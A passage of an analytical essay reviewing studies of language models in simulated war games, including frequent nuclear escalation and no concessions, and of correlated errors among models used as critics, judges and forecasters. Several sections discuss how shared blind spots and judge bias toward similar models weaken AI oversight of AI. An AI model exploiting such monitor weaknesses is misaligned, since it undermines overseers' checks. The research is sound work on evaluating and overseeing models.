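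Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not better stand-ins for people.

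The models' simulated discussions were also unrealistic. Team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling a model that all the members were strict pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. An official therefore could not have tested a plan against both a cautious and a reckless government by changing the members' descriptions.

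Other changes had large and sometimes perverse effects. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's instructions to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The models also made more aggressive choices when they simulated a discussion first. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression.

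### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. The games used seven crisis scenarios, including a dispute over minerals and a feared first strike.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
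|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games between two copies of the same model. Most of the nuclear attacks were limited strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

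GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but used nuclear weapons in every game with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. That is a sensible warning, but the games can't show that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. One briefing included the line "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Payne acknowledges this problem. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

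Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputation.

The game's design could explain the refusal more simply. The side that escalates further gains territory, and in several briefings the models read that backing down will bring disaster. Payne argues that the briefings did not determine the results, since models with the same briefing behaved very differently. His argument works for the differences between models, but it doesn't explain a refusal that all three shared. A version of the game in which compromise sometimes leads to a better outcome would be a better test.

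### Luck and wording

In a game with many turns, chance can change the outcome at many points. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how much models' answers to single questions vary by chance. They asked eight models what a state should do in 151 situations, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

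Suppose a game has ten decisions, and at each one a model makes its usual choice 80% of the time. It will make its usual choice at all ten in only about 11% of games (0.8¹⁰). An author who plays the game once will therefore probably see an unusual course of events, and will have no way of knowing that it was unusual.

The models' choices also varied with the prompt's wording and the country. Three of the eight models threatened or used nuclear weapons more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was an option. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect a real difference between states or a stereotype from the training data, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every run, shuffling the order of the options, varying the countries,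 and checking whether the list omits an option the model would have chosen.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six recent models with students who had played four crisis simulations at American universities. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17–33% of the time.

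The drop may come from how the models were prompted. The students discussed the results of the first round before starting the second, but the prompt asked the models for both rounds at once, so they could not react to what had happened. Allowing such reactions is the main reason for playing in turns. The study also doesn't report how often two groups of students would have agreed. If they would have agreed only half the time, a model that matches one group 54% of the time is doing as well as anyone could expect.

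The models in this study mostly justified their choices by citing stability and cooperation, and GPT-5.2 was among the most cooperative in tone. But in Payne's games with deadlines, it used nuclear weapons every time. The design of a game can evidently change a model's behaviour so much that neither result shows how GPT-5.2 would play a government in general.

### Habits of the models and gaps in the plan

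One objection to testing plans this way is that the games reveal the habits of AI models rather than those of the institutions they play, and Payne's results support it. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The governments and the crisis were the same, so the difference came from the models, and perhaps partly from chance. An official who concluded from the first game that such a crisis usually ends in nuclear threats would be generalizing mostly from how Claude and Gemini behave.

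Defenders can reply that a game only needs to expose a possibility the author overlooked. If a model playing a company finds that the agreement on pausing AI does not cover data centres abroad, the author can confirm the gap by reading the draft, even if the model behaves nothing like a real company. I think this reply succeeds for gaps like this, which someone can check without trusting the game.

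Playing out a scenario works less well when the discovery is itself a claim about behaviour. A game in which China secretly breaks the agreement on turn four adds little, since any negotiator already knows that a country might cheat. The negotiator needs to know how tempting cheating would be and how soon inspectors would notice, and a game can show this only as well as its players and rules represent the real ones.

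Models' habits can also keep some situations from arising in a game. Payne's models never made a concession, so none of the 21 games could show what happens when one side offers a compromise and the other has no plan for responding. Playing more games with the same models and rules would probably not help. The organiser could instead force one player to offer a compromise on a particular turn, or have a person play that role. Adding a different model helps only if it has different habits.

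Games can also produce too many possibilities. If 50 games produce 200 surprising moves, someone has to decide which deserve attention, and a move's frequency is a poor guide for the reasons above. GiveWell's staff had to make the same kind of choice with lists of only 15 objections.

### What would make the results trustworthy

The evidence that an author needs depends on what the game is for:

| Purpose | A suitable test |
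|---|---|
| Finding gaps in a plan | Remove a safeguard from a sound plan and see whether the players exploit its absence |
| Choosing between two plans | Check that the same plan does better with different models, wordings and repeated runs |
| Estimating how likely an outcome is | Compare the games with real decisions made after the models' training ended |
| Training staff for a crisis | Compare staff who practised with AI players and staff who practised with people in a later exercise |

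Estimating likelihood is the most demanding use of these simulations. Payne regards calibration against human behaviour as essential, but there are few real nuclear crises to compare with, and models have probably read about all of them. Human players are a useful substitute, but they also differ from the real institutions. Lamparth's experts knew that their decisions would not kill anyone, and Solopova's players were students rather than government leaders.

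Choosing between two plans is easier, because the players' habits may affect both equally. If models escalate too readily, they may do so under either of two proposed agreements, and the one that leads to fewer conflicts in the game could still be better. But the players' habits might also favour one plan. Players that never compromise would make an agreement based on threats look better than one based on negotiation.

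Testing whether games help find gaps in a plan would be easy. Researchers could take a carefully drafted agreement, delete the clause on data centres abroad, and play 20 games to see how often a player uses the loophole. They should also give the same model the altered draft and ask it for loopholes. If a single prompt finds the missing clause just as reliably, there is no reason to play the games for this purpose. The experiments by Rivera, Lamparth, Payne and Solopova cannot show which method finds gaps better, because they tested the players and not a plan.

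## When several models miss the same flaw

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, none of the models from three companies ever made a concession. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, every system missed the same seven errors. An author who shows a plan to three models and gets no serious objection may therefore learn little from the second and third beyond what the first provided. How much they add depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which researchers have mostly measured on questions with known answers.

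### Allowing for accuracy

Accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated, so the rate of agreement is a poor measure of how alike two models are. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Two models that are each right half the time, also with unrelated errors, will match on only 50%.

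Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that removes this chance agreement:

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share that their accuracy alone would produce. If the two 90% models match on 91% of questions, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions, more than five times the 1% that chance predicts.

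The team's own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), makes two changes. Models that choose different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that gives an answer 51% counts as close to one that gives it 49%. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. With four options per question, the agreement expected from unrelated models is

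*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / 3,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If both are 0.7, expected agreement is 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means that the models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The team could not establish why, though the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

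Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure on more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

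Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But accurate models also agreed more often even when they shared neither company nor architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An author who consulted such a pair could easily believe they had received two separate opinions.

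The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong on the same question. Anyone choosing a second critic also needs to know how often that happens, because a critic that misses a flaw gives no wrong answer to compare.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also affect how one model judges another's work. Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words. Nine judge models then marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions, while the small Qwen model scored 41%.

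All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the team allowed for the models' accuracy. This bias is broader than self-preference, in which a model favors its own family. A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer from any model if it would have given the same answer itself. So someone who drafts a plan with one company's model can't assume that a rival's model will catch the plan's mistakes.

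Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. The researchers graded each model's answers against the judge's own, so a correct answer got no credit if the judge had answered that question wrong. A critic that knows less than the author could similarly report sound reasoning as a flaw.

### When the questions are hard

Two models can also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and each model gets 5% of them wrong. The other half are hard, and each model gets 45% of them wrong. Within each half, the models' errors are unrelated.

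Each model is wrong on 25% of questions overall, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.25%. Instead, both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 20.25% of the hard ones, which averages 10.25%. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, even though the models share nothing but the questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards. (Garg also worked on the earlier study.) It used a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the unexplained agreement between models, and for some pairs made it slightly negative.

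The team also demonstrated a weakness in this method. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that falls in a blind spot shared by all the models looks hard. When the team analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity appeared only after the team added models from other companies. On the Hugging Face data, the remaining pattern matched who had built the models, which suggests that some shared habits are real. On Helm, the team could not tell whether they were.

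A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from AI models would help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether the first implies the second. 100 people had answered each question, and Kohli considered a question harder the more they disagreed. A majority vote of nine models from seven families was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or about 14% with a finer measure.

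However, Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of the 100 people chose it. On an ambiguous question, the nine models may have shared a reasonable interpretation rather than a mistake.

If three models find no flaws, what the author should try next depends on why they might have missed one. If the flaw is hard for anyone to find, another reviewer will probably need more time or better evidence, but if it is hard only for AI models, a person might notice it on a first reading.

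### How many forecasts three models are worth

Shared errors have a precise cost when someone averages several estimates. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors with the same variance, *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error is

[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the individual errors and the second from the pairs. The average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

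*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured *r* for three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model gave a probability for each of 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was about the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

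At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasts are equivalent to 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2, three forecasts are equivalent to 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.77 and 5 at 0.2.

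The formula describes how errors scatter, so it leaves out any bias the forecasts share. On average, each of the three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen by between 7 and 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts can't remove this shared bias.

The 0.77 also overstates how similarly the models judge. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two people forecast the chance of heads for a series of fair coin tosses, and each independently picks 40% or 60% at random. Both forecasts are far too low whenever the coin lands heads and far too high whenever it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though the forecasts are unrelated.

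Some of the 0.77 correlation is therefore due to shared luck. The human figures come from separate research, so they don't show how closely people's errors would have matched on these 568 questions. Spiro could make the comparison fairer by calculating the same correlation for individual Metaculus users.

This kind of luck doesn't affect rough estimates of fixed quantities, known as Fermi estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on such estimates. Across items, two models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme items. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's typical error for the item. Asking the same model 30 times can therefore average out the random variation, but not the error it makes every time.

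### Whether the models' bias reaches people

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. From before the launch to after it, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards those the three models later gave. They also moved towards what happened, as one would expect when people learn more.

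After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. For every 10 points between the models' forecast and the crowd's earlier one, the crowd moved about 0.2 points further towards the models, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. People with less experience might rely on a model more.

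A comparison by subject suggests that influence may have run from people to models instead. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases across five subjects already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. On technology questions, both the crowd and the models overestimated the chance of an event by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned this bias from human writing. If so, a person can share a model's blind spot without having used the model.

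The resemblance disappeared after the launch. Five subjects are too few to conclude much about either period, and one subject had only six questions after the launch.

### What three critics miss together

Critics' lists of objections aren't averaged, so the author can fix a fatal flaw even if only one critic in three finds it. The number of flaws that all three miss is therefore the important measure.

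Suppose each critic misses 40% of serious flaws. If they miss flaws independently, all three will miss 0.4³, or 6.4%. Now suppose that 30% of the flaws are invisible to all three. Each critic still misses 40% in total, so it misses one in seven of the visible flaws. Together the three miss

0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ = 0.302,

or about 30%. The second critic reduces the share of missed flaws from 40% to about 31%, and the third reduces it by only one more point. A hundred critics of this kind would still miss 30%.

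This makes additional empty reports less reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a plan has a serious flaw, and the critics never raise false alarms. One empty report lowers the chance to 29%. Three lower it to 23%, but an author who assumed that the critics miss flaws independently would calculate 6%.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude found 56 of 150 planted errors in one review. GPT-5.4 found 64 in one review, including 35 that Claude also found. Both models missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent.

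Pólya's proofreading formula underestimates the number of errors when applied to these lists. It gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The two reviews had found 85 different errors between them, so an author using the formula would have expected about 17 more, but there were 65.

### Adding a model from another company

Song mainly asked whether the second review should come from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean (code, tutorials and scripts for talks) and then planted five errors in each. Song ran 900 review sessions with Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

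One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two separate reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% on the documents with complete data, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the models came from different companies.

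The size of the gain is uncertain too. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds of reviews, and the main comparison used the best round. Many of Claude's reviews in that round were in English, while the program that matched objections to errors looked for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Still, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors across all the rounds, compared with 30–43% for pairs of Claude reviews.

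Claude did best on code, while the other companies' models did better on the tutorials. Plans and forecasts are more like tutorials than code, so this mildly supports having another company's model review a plan that Claude wrote. Song would need documents written by several models to show that Claude has particular trouble with its own prose.

Another company's model can also raise false objections because of gaps in its knowledge. Song attributed about 9% of those models' false objections to such gaps, and most of that 9% were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. An author can usually dismiss such an objection with a quick search.

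Newer models from different companies can still make very similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The effective number gives a rough comparison with the other panels:

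| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 | Spiro |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Those six and five small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |

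Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each question barely changed the result. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9.

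Hossain and colleagues made the panel much more varied by adding the five small models, whose errors were largely unrelated to those of the leading models. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. On the general questions, the majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On safety questions, the larger panel did better, with 71% against 68%.

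A weak model that differs from the others may be more useful for finding flaws than for voting, because its bad objections take time to read but don't cancel out a good one.

### Different roles, information and tools

Rewording the request does little to make models' errors more independent. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the answer options and made the models' output more random, and the effective number of independent voters stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

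Kohli did not assign characters to the models, but GiveWell's multi-agent system does. Lamparth and colleagues tried something similar in their war game, but describing the players as pacifists or as sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. A role is more likely to help if it comes with a separate job, such as checking every citation. Zubeldia and colleagues built a panel that worked this way, but it beat a single GPT-5.5 prompt only on the astrophysics papers.

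Giving critics different information is more promising. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that searches the literature before it writes. Its reviews of the same paper scored 0.31 for diversity, compared with at most 0.25 for other AI systems and 0.43 for human reviewers. The developers suspect its reviews vary because each run finds different papers, which lead to different questions. The diversity score doesn't show whether the reviews catch more flaws.

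Withholding information from reviewers helped less. Song gave some of them only the document, without the request that led to it, so that they would not just check one against the other. Gemini's scores rose by two or three points and GPT-5.4's did not change. Song did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

The best reason to give models different information is that some flaws can't be found from the document alone. For example, three models that read only a safety case will all miss a faulty scoring script, but a model with the test logs could find it. An author could give the logs to one model, the budget to another and the relevant research to a third.

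### People and mechanical checks

Human reviewers differ from each other more than AI reviewers do. In the study where 45 scientists rated criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim and colleagues found a 21% overlap between two AI reviewers of the same paper and a 3% overlap between two human reviewers. They concluded that a panel of only AI reviewers would probably narrow the range of views. But about a quarter of the AI's points were ones that no human had raised, so replacing the AI with another person would also lose some criticisms.

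*PRISM* (2026) describes a paper on which four human reviewers made 14 valid criticisms between them and one AI system made 14 on its own, with almost no overlap. Half of the human criticisms were about experimental design, while the AI focused more on equations, unstated assumptions and the limits of the method. This is only one paper, but its author would have missed nearly half of these criticisms with either the human reviews or the AI review alone.

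People can also notice flaws that every AI model tends to miss. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), all the models tested listed poor writing as a weakness less often than human reviewers did. This may matter more in a safety case, where an ambiguous sentence can hide a gap in the argument, than in a mathematical proof.

Kohli estimated that panels of ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the nine models. The comparison favours the people, because Kohli drew their answers from the same 100 responses that determined the correct answers. If people and models share biases, as Spiro's results suggest, a person chosen at random may not be much help. A forecaster worried about overconfidence about technology might do better to ask someone who has watched several technology projects run late.

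Mechanical checks also avoid the problem, because they don't depend on a model's judgement. More than 80 AI agents agreed that OpenSSL had the security flaw, but a single practical test showed that it didn't. Goel and colleagues recommend formal checks, such as testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

Such checks find only flaws that someone can define exactly. No program can list all the ways a rival government might respond to a treaty, and a forecast can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong.

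### From multiple choice to open-ended criticism

Most of the evidence for shared errors comes from tasks where a model chooses an answer. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because measuring similarity in free text is still difficult. A critic chooses which flaws to raise, and if it is limited to five objections, it may omit one it would have listed sixth. Two critics that omit the same flaw may therefore both be able to find it but rank it below others. The plan's author can test this by asking each critic directly about the part of the plan that contains the flaw.

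Agreement between critics is also harder to interpret. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used an AI model to extract the problems raised in conference reviews and match those that were the same. Gusev divided the number of shared problems by the length of the shorter list, so if one review lists eight problems, another lists five, and they have one in common, the overlap is 20%.

At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped an average of 4.5 points more than other pairs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found that AI reviews were less varied than human ones.

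AI use doesn't explain the whole increase, since overlap also rose among reviews that the detector had not flagged, although some of those reviewers may have used AI too. More overlap also doesn't necessarily mean worse reviewing. If a paper has one fatal flaw, ideally every reviewer finds it. Gusev counted problems without checking whether they were real, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the overlap came from reviewers making the same mistake. A third review still added more than five new problems in 2027, down from about six the year before.

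Models can also agree on a false objection, which may do more harm in practice than missing the same flaw. An author who gets the same objection from three models will probably treat it as confirmed and could spend weeks redesigning a plan around it. If the models all misread the same sentence in the same way, their agreement provides little more evidence than one model's objection.

These studies used sentence questions, forecasts and pairs of answers, so an author can't tell from them how often two particular critics will miss the same flaw in a safety case. A small test with planted flaws would be more informative. Suppose critic A finds 12 of 20 planted flaws. Critic B finds 11, including 10 that A also found, and critic C finds seven, including four that A missed. Although B finds more flaws than C, C is the better critic to add to A because A and C together find 16 flaws, while A and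 B find 13.
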